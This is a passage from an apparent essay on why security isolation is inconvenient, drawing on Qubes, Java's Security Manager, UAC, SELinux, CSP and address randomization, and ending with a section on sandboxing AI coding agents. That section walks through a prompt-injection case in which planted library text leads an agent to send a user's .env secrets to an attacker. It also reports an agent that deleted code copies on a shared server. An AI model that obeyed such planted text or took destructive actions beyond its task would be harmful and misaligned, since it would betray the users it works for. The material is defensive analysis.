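Qubes may also be successful without becoming popular. Suppose using it takes ten extra minutes per working day, or about 40 hours a year. Herley's formula implies that someone who would lose ten hours to an attack shouldn't use it, even if they were sure to be attacked every year and Qubes always prevented it. If Qubes lowers the yearly risk by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only if an attack would do more than 4,000 hours' worth of harm, or about two years of full-time work. Few people have that much to lose from a malicious attachment, but a journalist whose source could go to prison does.

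SecureDrop Workstation is built for such journalists. SecureDrop is a system through which whistleblowers send documents to news organizations, and the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation leads its development. The foundation has long been a partner of the Qubes project and sponsored its 2026 summit (Qubes OS (2026)). In SecureDrop's older setup, journalists download documents on one computer and carry them on a USB drive to another that never goes online. The workstation saves them this work by replacing the second computer with isolated qubes on the same machine.

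The workstation's developers also design the qubes and the rules between them for a single task, so journalists don't start with an empty system. Maintenance is easier too. When the workstation's templates needed a newer version of Linux in December 2026, SecureDrop included it in the regular updates and told users they didn't have to do anything.

Automation has caused problems here too. In November, SecureDrop's *Advisory* disclosed a serious flaw in the code that automatically connects USB devices to the right qube. An attacker who had taken over one qube could have connected any device to it. The developers had released a fix and knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but administrators had to check their logs.

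### Application Guard, which did the sorting by list

Microsoft tried to hide the same mechanism from users almost completely. Microsoft Defender Application Guard, a Windows feature for organizations, opened untrusted websites and Office documents in a virtual machine. Administrators listed the websites and networks they trusted, and Windows treated everything else as untrusted (Wagensonner 2025, *Deprecation of Microsoft Defender Application Guard*). An employee who clicked a link to an unlisted website saw a new browser window with a notice that Application Guard had opened the site in a safe environment (Neowin, *Microsoft deprecates Microsoft Defender Application Guard for Edge*).

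Employees had nothing to sort, because there were only two compartments and the administrator's list determined which one to use. This was much less work than Qubes requires, but it also separated less, since unlisted websites opened in the same untrusted compartment whether they were harmless or hostile. The administrator also had to keep the list current, or a new supplier's website would open in the wrong compartment.

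Microsoft announced in December 2023 that it would stop developing Application Guard for its Edge browser, and left the feature out of the version of Windows 11 released in October 2024. Microsoft (2026) scheduled the removal of the remaining support in Edge for late September. Microsoft is also removing the Office version in stages until 2027, and documents that used to open in a virtual machine now open in Protected View, a restricted mode of Office (Microsoft, *Application Guard for Office is being removed*, 2025).

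The stated reason for withdrawing Application Guard was to "streamline our security offerings" and concentrate on more advanced protection, which doesn't show whether the feature was too slow, too expensive to maintain or too little used. One reader replied to Wagensonner that customers would never learn the real reason and praised how smoothly the feature had worked. Application Guard was off by default, so few organizations may have tried it. Microsoft expected the 2026 removal to affect relatively few devices, but newer versions of Windows had already lost the feature by then. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that employees disliked it.

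Wagensonner acknowledges that none of the suggested replacements does the same job. One of them, Windows Sandbox, still provides a temporary virtual machine but is not connected to Edge or Office. An employee has to suspect a file, start the sandbox and open the file there, whereas Application Guard used the administrator's list to determine what to isolate.

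## Leaving the policy to programmers and administrators, as Java did

Application Guard's administrators only had to list the websites they trusted, but Java required much more. From 1998 its sandbox could limit each part of a program to particular files, network addresses and system settings, but a programmer or administrator had to list them all, and few did. Java's developers disabled the mechanism in 2025. A year later they removed what remained of applets, the small web programs the sandbox was first built for.

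### The original sandbox

An applet was a Java program, such as a game or a business tool, embedded in a web page. The browser downloaded the applet's compiled code and ran it with an add-on called the Java plug-in, so a user could run a stranger's program just by visiting a page.

Java 1.0, released in 1996, placed the same restrictions on every applet. According to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025), an applet couldn't open the user's files or connect to any computer except the one it came from, and it needed permission to print. Programs already installed on the computer had full access. Whenever a program called Java's library to open a file, the library first checked with the Security Manager, which approved or refused such requests.

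Only Sun Microsystems, Java's maker, had to write a policy, but its engineers struggled to enforce it. Gong, who led the later redesign, gives the example of a font file in *Java Security Architecture Revisited*. Java's library has to read the file to display an applet's text, but the applet shouldn't be able to open it directly. The Security Manager inferred which was happening from the number of calls between itself and the nearest applet code. Any change to the library could make the inference wrong, and Gong blames this method for many security holes.

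### Full access with one click

The sandbox also blocked useful applets. A photo shop's applet, for example, couldn't read the pictures that a customer wanted to print. Java 1.1 therefore introduced signed applets. The programmer signed the applet with a certificate, and the user chose in a dialog whether to run it. A user who accepted gave the applet the same access as an installed program, so the photo shop's applet could read the whole disk when it needed only a few pictures.

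In 2010 CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that the dialog defaulted to "Always trust content from this publisher." Users who accepted that default would not be asked before running the publisher's later applets.

A signature identifies whoever signed the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. According to Dark Reading's *Researcher Pokes Holes In Java 7 Security*, Will Dormann, an analyst at CERT/CC, complained that Java confused who wrote a program with what the program may do. He advised programmers not to sign their applets, because a badly written applet could do little harm inside the sandbox but could do almost anything outside it.

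By 2013 Oracle, which had bought Sun, was instead recommending that programmers sign all applets, including those that needed no special access. Krebs on Security (2013) reported that unsigned applets triggered a red warning, while signed ones got full access by default. The dialogs therefore made the less restricted applets look safer. Duckware's *Java Code Signing Failures* showed that even an applet containing no instructions drew the worst warning. SEI notes that from version 7 update 21, programmers could sign an applet and still keep it in the sandbox, but Duckware's developer found this hard to do.

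### A policy for one small program

Gong's redesign, released in 1998 as Java 1.2, replaced the two levels of trust with a policy file that could cover any Java program. Each entry lists what certain code may do, identifying that code by where it came from and, optionally, who signed it.

Suppose Ana writes a program that reads her sales figures, fetches an exchange rate from a website and writes a report. Her policy might be:

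```
grant codeBase "file:/home/ana/report.jar" {
  permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ana/sales.csv", "read";
  permission java.io.FilePermission "/home/ana/report.txt", "write";
  permission java.net.SocketPermission "rates.example.com:443", "connect";
  permission java.util.PropertyPermission "user.home", "read";
};
```

The first three permissions follow from what the program does, but the fourth is easy to miss. Ana's program asks Java for the location of her home folder, which Java treats as protected information. If she leaves out this permission, the program fails with an error. To find all the permissions she needs, she has to know how each library operation behaves or keep running the program until nothing fails.

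A developer can't save effort by protecting only what matters most to her. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the official proposal to retire the Security Manager, describes a developer who only wants to limit a program to reading files in one directory. She still has to list permissions for everything else the program does, because the policy language can't allow everything except reading files outside that directory.

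*Inferring Java Security Policies through Dynamic Sandboxing* (Inoue and Forrest) proposed automatically learning the minimum policy for a program by observing it as it runs. But a program observed in March may not use the feature that prepares the annual accounts until December. Someone still has to decide whether a new request is an attack or a rare but legitimate use.

### Checking every caller on the stack

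As a program's parts call one another, the computer keeps a list of unfinished calls, known as the stack. Java 1.2 allowed an operation only if every caller on the stack had permission for it. Without this check, a hostile applet could have called a more trusted library to read a file on its behalf.

Suppose Ana adds a charting library, chart.jar, that reads its colors from a settings file. Her policy lets the library read that file but doesn't give the same permission to report.jar, her own program. When report.jar asks for a chart, the check starts with the most recent caller:

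| Caller | May read the settings file | Ordinary check | Check if chart.jar declares privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's file-reading code | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| chart.jar | Yes | Continue | Allow the read and stop |
| report.jar | No | Refuse | Never reached |

The ordinary check blocks a harmless read. Ana can fix this by giving report.jar a permission that its own code doesn't need. Or the library's author can declare privilege, which makes Java ignore the library's callers. But the author then has to make sure no caller can misuse the library. Mullan considers this far beyond the interest of most developers.

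The easiest solution was to grant AllPermission, a permission that allows everything. Gong and Schemers had warned in *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (1998) that such catch-all permissions were risky. Even at Sun, an engineer copied and altered system code so that his library wouldn't have to declare its privileges. Gong's team found the copy during a security audit.

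The checks also took time. On a 1997 workstation, Gong and Schemers measured about 175 microseconds for a check with four parts on the stack and 334 with 22. A program that made a thousand checks a second would have spent between 17 and 33 percent of its time on them. The checks took less time for later users, because computers became much faster and the test ran without the compiler that speeds up Java programs. Even so, Mullan describes the slowdown as often unacceptable, but gives no measurements.

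### How programmers used the Security Manager

In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) compared how the Security Manager was used by harmless open-source programs and by exploits, which are programs written to attack a flaw. Developers regularly misunderstood or misused the mechanism, and the harmless programs used only part of its flexibility. From the differences between the harmless programs and the exploits, the researchers derived two rules, one restricting changes to the Security Manager while a program runs and the other restricting the ways code could gain privileges. Together the rules stopped a representative set of exploits without breaking the harmless programs. Some of the flexibility that made Java's sandbox complicated was therefore more useful to attackers than to programmers.

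Java's maintainers reached a similar conclusion about demand. According to Mullan, only a handful of applications, such as the search software Elasticsearch, came with a policy limiting what they could do. Elasticsearch is evidence that a team that knows its program well can write one policy for all its users. The Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line, so most people never had to write a policy. In *JEP 486*, the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, Mullan and Buckley add that most of the few applications that turned it on granted all permissions to their code.

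The Security Manager also created work for Java's maintainers. More than 1,000 methods in Java's library had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to declare privilege. Even getting the current time could require declaring privilege, because the library had to read its time-zone file. Engineers reviewed every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind, although hardly anyone used it. It also did not protect against 19 of the 25 kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous.

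Java 17 began warning users in 2021 that the Security Manager would be removed, and Mullan and Buckley report hardly any discussion of the warnings. Companies that stayed on older versions never saw them, so the lack of discussion is only moderately good evidence that few people relied on the Security Manager. But Tomcat, Ant and other well-known projects also dropped their support for it. Java 24 disabled it in 2025. Java's maintainers recommend isolating the whole program with the operating system, containers or virtual machines, which can restrict a program without needing information about how its parts call one another.

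Firmstone disagreed in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, defending the mechanism on the grounds of least privilege. Gong believed that his design had probably kept countless coding mistakes from becoming security failures. Either may be right about programs with a careful policy, but too few programs had one to change the overall result. Researchers had also paid little attention to the people who had to write the policies. *A Theory and Tools for Applying Sandboxes Effectively*, a thesis that reviewed sandboxing research from 2004 to 2014, found that the research often ignored usability for the people who deploy sandboxes.

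### How applets left the browser

In August 2012 and January 2013, criminals used previously unknown flaws to escape the applet sandbox. The August attack gained extra rights through Java's trusted code and then switched off the Security Manager. Users could be attacked just by visiting a web page. In January the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers.

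Java had other failures like these. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, collects 87 publicly available exploits. Fixes also reached users slowly, because Java had to be updated separately from the browser. *Java Every-Days*, by Gorenc and Spellman, cites figures from the security company Websense that 93 percent of Java installations lacked the latest fixes a month after their release.

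Oracle and the browser vendors responded by interrupting users. Firefox began requiring a click before running Java, and Oracle changed Java's default settings so that unsigned applets needed the user's approval. Later versions of Java blocked most unsigned applets. According to Oracle's Java 8 tutorial, users had to accept even applets that would stay in the sandbox. The original sandbox was meant to let people run unknown applets without having to judge them.

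Chrome stopped supporting the Java plug-in in 2015 and Firefox in 2017. By 2021 every browser vendor had dropped such plug-ins or announced plans to, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 398*. *JEP 504* (Race, 2024) proposed deleting the remaining applet code because no current browser could run applets and Java could no longer sandbox them. Java 26 removed the code in March 2026.

### How much of the failure was about usability

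Usability accounts for most of the Security Manager's failure in ordinary programs but only a small part of the disappearance of applets.

For ordinary programs, the best evidence comes from applications whose developers turned on the Security Manager and then granted every permission. These applications ran the slower checks and got almost no protection, so speed can't have been what stopped their developers from writing a proper policy. The work of finding the right permissions is a much better explanation. Slowness may have discouraged other developers from turning on the Security Manager at all, and some surely saw no threat that justified the trouble.

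Applets needed no such policy from their programmers, and most of their decline came before the warnings of 2013. According to TFiR, a technology news site, they did not stay relevant after the initial excitement. Slow start-up probably hurt them in the 1990s, when users had to wait for the applet to download over a phone line and then for Java to start. But applets didn't recover when computers and connections became much faster. Flash became popular for games and video in the meantime even though it also needed a plug-in, so the need for a plug-in doesn't explain the decline by itself.

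Applets declined more because other technology displaced them than because of sandbox escapes or security warnings. By the mid-2000s JavaScript could fetch new data without reloading the page, which removed the need for many applets. The iPhone, introduced in 2007, never ran them. These changes would have made applets rare on public websites even if the sandbox had been perfect. The repeated escapes then gave browser vendors a strong reason to get rid of the remaining applets, many of which were in companies' internal systems. The warnings also drove users away, but mainly because the sandbox had already failed. This ranking of causes relies on the order of events, because there are no good counts of why individual websites gave up their applets.

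JavaScript is the closest comparison because it ran in the same browsers from about the same time, under a rule much like that of the original applet sandbox. A page's script couldn't open the user's files, and the same-origin policy kept it from reading other websites' pages. Programmers didn't write a policy, and users didn't have to approve each script. When browser vendors later gave scripts access to things like the camera, they added each one with its own prompt, so a page could take a picture without needing access to the whole disk.

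Attackers escaped from JavaScript's confinement too, but browser vendors controlled the whole system, so they could deliver fixes automatically and eventually add site isolation. JavaScript also started faster than an applet and could change the page around it directly, so the fixed rule was only one of its advantages. Its success still shows that web programs could become very useful without a separate policy for each one. The fixed rule excluded programs that needed the whole disk, such as backup tools, which people still had to install.

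## How to tell whether a cost can be removed

Qubes OS and Java's policy files left users and programmers with decisions that software could not make for them. Phones and JavaScript served similar purposes but avoided most of those decisions, and messaging apps avoided most of the decisions about keys that PGP required. Comparing each success with its unsuccessful counterpart suggests why it succeeded, but three pairs can support only a rough test.

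### What separates the pairs

JavaScript is best paired with Java's policy files rather than the original applet sandbox, because that sandbox also had a fixed rule and applets disappeared largely for other reasons. A condition belongs in the test if it holds for the success but not the failure in at least two pairs, and no pair shows the reverse.

Chrome and Android both set their boundaries using distinctions the system already makes, such as web address or app identity. This distinguishes phones from Qubes, but it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures in the other pairs. PGP users had already chosen a recipient, just as messaging users do, and Java's policy files identified code by where it came from. Java programmers still had to write down what each piece of code could do, so an existing distinction helps only if it comes with a rule for what to allow.

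All three pairs support the condition that one rule must suit nearly everyone. WhatsApp looks up every contact's key the same way, whereas PGP users each decided whose keys to trust. Android gives every app a private directory, but Rutkowska's 13 compartments would suit few other people. Browsers apply the same-origin policy to every page's scripts, while Ana's sales program needed its own list of permissions.

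It also helps if little has to cross the boundary, or if what does cross goes through a narrow channel. Phone apps work mostly with their own files, and a picker can give them one photo at a time. Bob, the journalist who uses Qubes, has to move documents between compartments for his job. Java programs routinely needed files and settings that a web page's script didn't need. PGP and messaging apps don't differ in this respect, since both pass only messages between people.

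In all three successes, a platform owner could pay for the work and press others to go along with it. Meta controls WhatsApp at both ends of a conversation, and Apple and Google can reject apps that ignore their rules. Money alone was not enough for Sun, which paid for permission checks throughout Java's library but couldn't make programmers write policies.

The pairs don't suggest that a measure has to be introduced in stages for its inconvenience to be removed. Phones had private directories from the start, and Qubes is still inconvenient even though its users can add one compartment at a time. Stages helped HTTPS and site isolation because the web was already in use, so they matter when rolling out a measure to an existing system.

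That leaves three conditions: the same rule works for nearly everyone, little has to cross the boundary or it crosses only in narrow ways, and the platform owner has money and influence. Four other measures show how well these conditions predict whether an inconvenience can be removed.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Before Windows Vista, most home Windows computers had a single account with full control of the system, so every program the owner started had full control too. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which gave programs ordinary rights by default. When a program tried to install software or turn off the firewall, for example, Windows asked the user for approval on a protected screen that malware could not imitate.

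Only the condition about the platform owner held, because Microsoft could press programmers to stop requiring extra rights. Whether a change was welcome depended on what the user was doing, and a great many programs needed approval. The test therefore predicts that programmers would do much of their share of the work, but users would keep getting prompts.

Fathi, who ran core Windows development at Microsoft, reports in *User Account Control* that 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered prompts in Vista's first months. By August 2008 the number was 168,149, a drop of 78 percent. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell only from 50 to 33 percent, partly because Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. Fathi also expected people to see fewer prompts as their computers aged and they installed less software, so programmers weren't responsible for the whole decline.

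Users approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after its first major update. These percentages don't prove carelessness, because someone who has just started an installation should approve it. A laboratory study is better evidence, because only 13 percent of its participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a prompt.

Few people turned UAC off. It was on in 88 percent of consumer sessions in late 2007, up from 84 percent, according to Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?*. But the setting was hard to find, and leaving UAC on does little good if people approve every prompt.

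Microsoft hasn't been able to remove the inconvenience of Windows approval prompts in almost two decades, despite its wealth and control of the platform. Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts partly by no longer asking when users changed Windows settings, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Microsoft has since built a stricter successor that requires approval every time and runs approved programs under a hidden separate account. Microsoft released it in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it and promised a later release, according to its *Administrator protection*. Approved programs can lose access to network drives and to their usual settings, and Microsoft advises against using the feature on computers that need Windows' Linux subsystem.

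### SELinux with and without a ready-made policy

SELinux is a Linux mechanism that blocks every action its policy doesn't allow. It is useful for checking the test because both ordinary users and platform owners have written policies for it.

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) asked 39 people, many of them computing students, to restrict the Opera browser and a game. Each person tried three systems in random order. With SELinux, users built the policy using both graphical tools and typed commands. AppArmor monitored the program as it ran and prompted the user about each thing the program accessed. With FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system, users chose a description such as "Web Browser", for which the researchers had already written the rules.

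| Result for the browser | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who put a policy into force | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| People whose browser then still ran | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Average usability score out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |

People did far better with FBAC-LSM, which let them choose a rule that someone else had written for all browsers, than with SELinux or AppArmor. The researchers had a stake in FBAC-LSM, but the gap is large and directly supports the condition about rules. With AppArmor, some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. The SELinux counts leave out seven virtual machines that froze at start-up, apparently because of rules the participants had written.

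Android uses SELinux without involving phone owners. Google and the device makers write the policy, and the services it restricts are much the same on every phone of a given model. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 4.3 only recorded violations, Android 4.4 enforced the policy for a few crucial services, and Android 5.0 enforced it for everything. Google also put pressure on manufacturers through the Android Open Source Project's *9.7. Kernel Security Features*, which requires them to enforce the policy throughout the system and forbids them to weaken its core rules. All three conditions hold, and SELinux causes phone owners almost no inconvenience, as the test predicts.

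Desktop Linux falls between these cases because its makers supply a policy but can't foresee every program. openSUSE's Tumbleweed, a version of Linux, turned on SELinux by default for new installations in February 2025 (openSUSE's *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* (2025)). Windows games then failed to run until the player typed a command that relaxed one of the rules. Installing openSUSE's own package of Steam or Lutris, two game programs, relaxes the rule automatically (openSUSE's *SELinux* (2025)). People who get those programs through Flatpak, a separate distribution system, still have to relax the rule themselves.

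openSUSE's solution spares people who don't play games any loss of security. For those who do, however, the relaxed rule covers all the programs that SELinux leaves unconfined, so installing Steam also weakens protection for other software on that computer.

### Content Security Policy

Suppose an attacker posts a customer review containing a script on a shop's website. If the shop's software fails to remove the script, every visitor's browser runs it as if the shop had written it. This attack is called cross-site scripting. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets the shop send the browser a list of the places scripts may come from, so that the browser blocks the attacker's script.

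None of the three conditions holds for such lists. Every website needs a different list, many websites load scripts from a dozen other companies, and browser vendors can enforce a list but can't write it. If the test is right, programmers will still have to do this work, and many will avoid it.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues found 26,011 different Content Security Policies in Google's search index and could bypass 94.72 percent of them. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63 percent allowed any script written directly into the page, which is where an injected script ends up. Programmers often allow this because their own pages contain such scripts, and moving them would mean rewriting large parts of the website.

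Long lists were also weak, because an attacker needs only one host that can be made to serve a harmful script. If one host in five has such a flaw, a list of 12 hosts has a 93 percent chance of including at least one flawed host. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8 percent of policies that long.

CSP had spread to 21.9 percent of websites by 2025, according to Web Almanac's *Security*. Its most common uses are now to upgrade a page's requests to HTTPS and to control which sites may embed the page. Each appears in roughly half of all policies, and a programmer can often copy the instructions unchanged from another website. Among policies with rules for scripts, 92 percent still include a permission for scripts written into the page, although browsers ignore that permission in some of them. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a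 lower figure of 46.8 percent because it also counts the many policies without rules for scripts.

The test gives the wrong answer about CSP in at least one place, Google. Weichselbaum and colleagues, who worked there, proposed replacing the list with a nonce, a new random number the server generates each time it serves a page. The server puts the number in the policy and in every script tag it writes itself, and the browser runs only scripts with the right number. An attacker who posted a review yesterday can't have guessed today's number. Programmers still have to add the numbers to their pages, but the same rule now works for every website.

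Cross-site scripting fell from 30 percent of Google's payments for reported vulnerabilities in 2018 to 4.1 percent in 2023, according to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, which credits Google's move to CSP. Report URI sells CSP tools, and the share would also fall if Google paid more for other kinds of flaws. Still, Google controls its websites and the tools that build them, so it is a platform owner for its own pages. Anyone who applied the test to the web as a whole would have wrongly advised Google against CSP.

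### Address randomization

An attacker who exploits a memory-safety error often has to know where certain instructions are in memory. Address randomization puts them in a different place each time a program starts. By 2012 Linux did this for shared libraries, but it could randomize the main program's location only if the program was compiled in a special form.

The test predicts that this cost can be removed, since the same rule works for every program, nothing has to cross a boundary, and the makers of a Linux system compile most of its programs themselves. Yet Ubuntu 11.10 used the special form for only 27 programs, because it made programs slower. Payer's *Too much PIE is bad for performance* measured an average slowdown of 10 percent, and a maximum of 26 percent, on 32-bit Intel processors. Those processors have only eight registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a program is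 working on, and the special form occupied one of them.

Processors that run 64-bit programs have 16 registers and can locate instructions without giving up a register. A quick test on the same computer showed an average slowdown of 3.6 percent. *F22 System Wide Change* (Jelinek, 2015) quotes and replies to a Fedora developer who, by January 2015, was convinced that 64-bit programs should use the position-independent form by default. In 2017 the blogger Flameeyes added a note to *The PIE is not exactly a lie…* (2009) saying that its original conclusion was out of date and that everyone now had reason to use this form.

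The test was right about the eventual outcome but would have misled a designer in 2012, because it ignores processor time and memory. The burden on users fell mostly because people bought different computers. The test has the same weakness with site isolation on phones, which meets all three conditions even though many phones have too little memory for it. A designer therefore has to measure the load on the machine separately.

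### How much the choice of cases matters

People chose these cases knowing how they turned out, so a condition could fit them by luck. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with success, and a coin toss decides whether it holds for each measure. In any one pair, it has a 1 in 4 chance of holding only for the success, a 1 in 4 chance of holding only for the failure, and a 1 in 2 chance of holding for both or neither. The entry rule requires at least two pairs in favor and none against, and the condition has a 7 in 64 chance, or 11 percent, of passing it. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one passes is 44 percent, but the chance that three do is only about 1 percent.

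Even that 1 percent overstates how good the test is, because whoever judges whether "little" crosses a boundary already knows whether the measure succeeded. The outcomes of the four additional measures are well known too. The conditions also depend on one another, since a platform owner often writes the rule for everybody.

A broad survey of websites reduces this problem because it covers measures regardless of how they turned out. Report URI's founder has scanned the million most popular websites every day since 2016. In June 2026, 44 percent of those that responded supported a new key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers, mainly because Cloudflare and Google had turned it on by default. Only 2,715 of the 314,878 websites that set cookies used name prefixes that make the cookies harder to tamper with. The prefixes are free, but each website's programmers have to adopt them. The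 survey supports the platform-owner condition but provides little evidence about the other two.

Predictions would be better evidence. Passkeys satisfy the conditions about rules and platform owners, but users have to move them between brands of device and replace them after a loss. The test therefore implies that signing in will remain easy, while switching device brands and recovering from a loss will stay troublesome for longer. If LY Corporation ends passwords in spring 2027 and few users get locked out, the condition about crossing will look less important.

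### Early verdicts and hidden costs

Some costs look permanent only because people measured them too early. Critics once considered HTTPS too slow for general use, but it now carries 98.8 percent of requests from mobile browsers in the Web Almanac's data. Early statistics can also mislead. In one count of computers running the Linux system Fedora, 46.7 percent had SELinux turned on. Morris, in *SELinux smolt stats*, asked for the figure for Fedora 8 alone, whose computers had reported their SELinux status from the start, and it was 94 percent. Morris wasn't sure what the numbers meant. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, gave an overall figure of 68.9 percent by July 2010 but warned of gaps in the data.

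The kind of burden a security measure imposes is a better guide to whether that burden will shrink. Faster processors and more memory made address randomization practical without any change to the idea. Better hardware did not help programmers who had to list trusted scripts. Nine years after Weichselbaum and colleagues' study, about nine in ten policies with script rules still included the permission for scripts written into the page. A new design can also remove decisions people have to make, as messaging apps did 20 years after PGP, so a bad result for one design does not show that other designs will fail.

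A security measure can also seem to have become more convenient when it has only stopped protecting users. The Android apps that accepted any certificate were easy to use, and a website with a useless CSP still counts as having one. The only reliable check is to try the original attack again, as Weichselbaum and colleagues did on a large scale. Other measures replace inconvenience with dependence, such as WhatsApp users' reliance on the company's key directory. Few of the measures here have good figures for both users' effort and attacks prevented, so some drawbacks have probably gone unnoticed.

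### The conditions applied

The first six rows of the table are the pairs. The candidate conditions are partly based on HTTPS certificates, site isolation and passkeys, so only the last five rows come close to an independent check of those conditions.

| Measure | One rule suits nearly everyone | Little or narrow crossing | Platform owner can pay and press | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low for users |
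| PGP | No | Yes | No | High |
| Phone apps' private files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Qubes OS | No | No | No | High |
| JavaScript's fixed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Java's policy files | No | No | Could pay, couldn't press | High until withdrawal |
| Free HTTPS certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Site isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low on desktops, higher on phones |
| Passkeys | Yes | No | Yes | Low for signing in, higher for recovery |
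| User Account Control | No | No | Yes | Users still get prompts |
| SELinux with users' own policies | No | No | No | High |
| SELinux on Android | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low for phone owners |
| CSP with lists of hosts | No | No | No | High, or no protection |
| Address randomization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low on 64-bit computers |

A designer can apply the test as follows:

1. List every cost and who bears it. Keep decisions separate from processor time and memory, and measure the last two on the weakest computers that people will use.
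2. Write one rule and run it without enforcing it, as SELinux's permissive mode and CSP's report-only mode allow. Count how many people would need an exception during normal work, including rare jobs such as the annual accounts.
3. Count what crosses the boundary in a typical week. For each crossing, look for something the user already does that shows what they want, such as choosing a photo.
4. Name the organization that will maintain the rule, and find out what it can do about programmers who ignore it. If no such organization exists for everyone, look for a smaller group that has one, such as a single company or the newsrooms that use SecureDrop.
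5. Enforce the rule for a few people first, then try the original attack on their computers.

If steps 2 and 3 reveal many exceptions and crossings that depend on individual judgment, better engineering of the same design probably won't help. The designer can narrow the purpose, change the design, or accept that only people with a lot to lose will use it.

After release, the first sign of failure to look for is people switching the measure off. If few people do, that is reassuring only if the switch is easy to find, which it wasn't in Vista.

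People who approve everything are harder to detect, because most requests are legitimate. The designer can compare approval rates for requests that users expected and requests they didn't, as Cao and colleagues did for Android. If the two rates are the same, the prompts are probably useless.

Users may also merge compartments, as Alice did with her clients' projects in Qubes. Programmers do something similar when they grant a Java program every permission or let a web page run any script written into it. The measure still appears to be on then, so the designer has to check how much each program or compartment can reach and whether that amount grows over time.

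## What isolating an AI agent costs today and who pays

AI agents work with files, programs and accounts that existed long before them, so isolating them is more like adding a sandbox to the Mac than designing a new phone. Developers of coding agents first asked users to approve each command, and users approved nearly all of them. Since 2025 developers have relied more on boundaries that limit what a command can reach. Users see far fewer prompts when an agent runs inside such a boundary, but some of their tools don't work there, and company administrators have new work.

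### Instructions planted in a file

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model's commands on the user's computer. The program returns the output of each command to the model, which uses it to choose the next one. Unless something restricts them, these commands have the same access as the user.

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find out why her program's tests fail:

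1. The agent opens the instructions for a library that her program uses. An attacker has added a sentence telling readers to send a file named .env to a certain address before running the tests.
2. The model receives this sentence in the same stream of text as Ana's request and may treat it as part of the task.
3. The model writes a command that reads .env, where Ana keeps the password to her company's database, and sends the contents to the attacker.
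4. The operating system allows the command, because Ana may read her own files and use the internet.

The attack needs no flaw in the operating system or the library's code. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted other copies of the code from a shared server. Isolation limits the damage in both cases.

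### Approving every command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally read files freely but asked users before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93 percent of these prompts and became less attentive as they saw more of them. The approval rate had reached 97 percent by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

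As with Windows Vista's prompts, the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but an experiment offers better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

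The testers worked in a test environment and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing the prompts. But even people who rejected dangerous commands three times as often as these testers would still have approved more than half of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers outside the AI companies, found a similar pattern among 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

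Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model review the commands. It became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the testers' study. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that it stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of a small sample of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode makes most of the decisions for users, but a command it wrongly approves can still do anything the agent's access allows.

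### A container, a sandbox and a virtual machine

Anthropic limits that access in three ways, depending on the product. Its chat website, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container, which gives a group of programs its own files and keeps them apart from everything else on the server:

1. The user uploads a spreadsheet, for example, and asks for a chart.
2. Anthropic starts a container on its own servers.
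3. The model writes a program that draws the chart, and the program runs in the container.
4. The user downloads the chart, and the container's files disappear after the session.

The code cannot reach the user's computer. The user has to upload whatever the agent needs, and has no lasting workspace to return to.

Claude Code instead works on the user's computer, where it can use an operating-system sandbox:

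1. Ana starts Claude Code in her project folder and turns the sandbox on.
2. Claude Code has the operating system start each shell command with restrictions, which also apply to every program the command starts.
3. The command can read most of Ana's files, but it can change only those in the project folder and a temporary folder.
4. Internet connections go through a separate program that allows only approved addresses. When a command needs a new one, Ana gets a prompt.
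5. If the sandbox blocks something a command needs, the agent may ask to run that command again without the sandbox.

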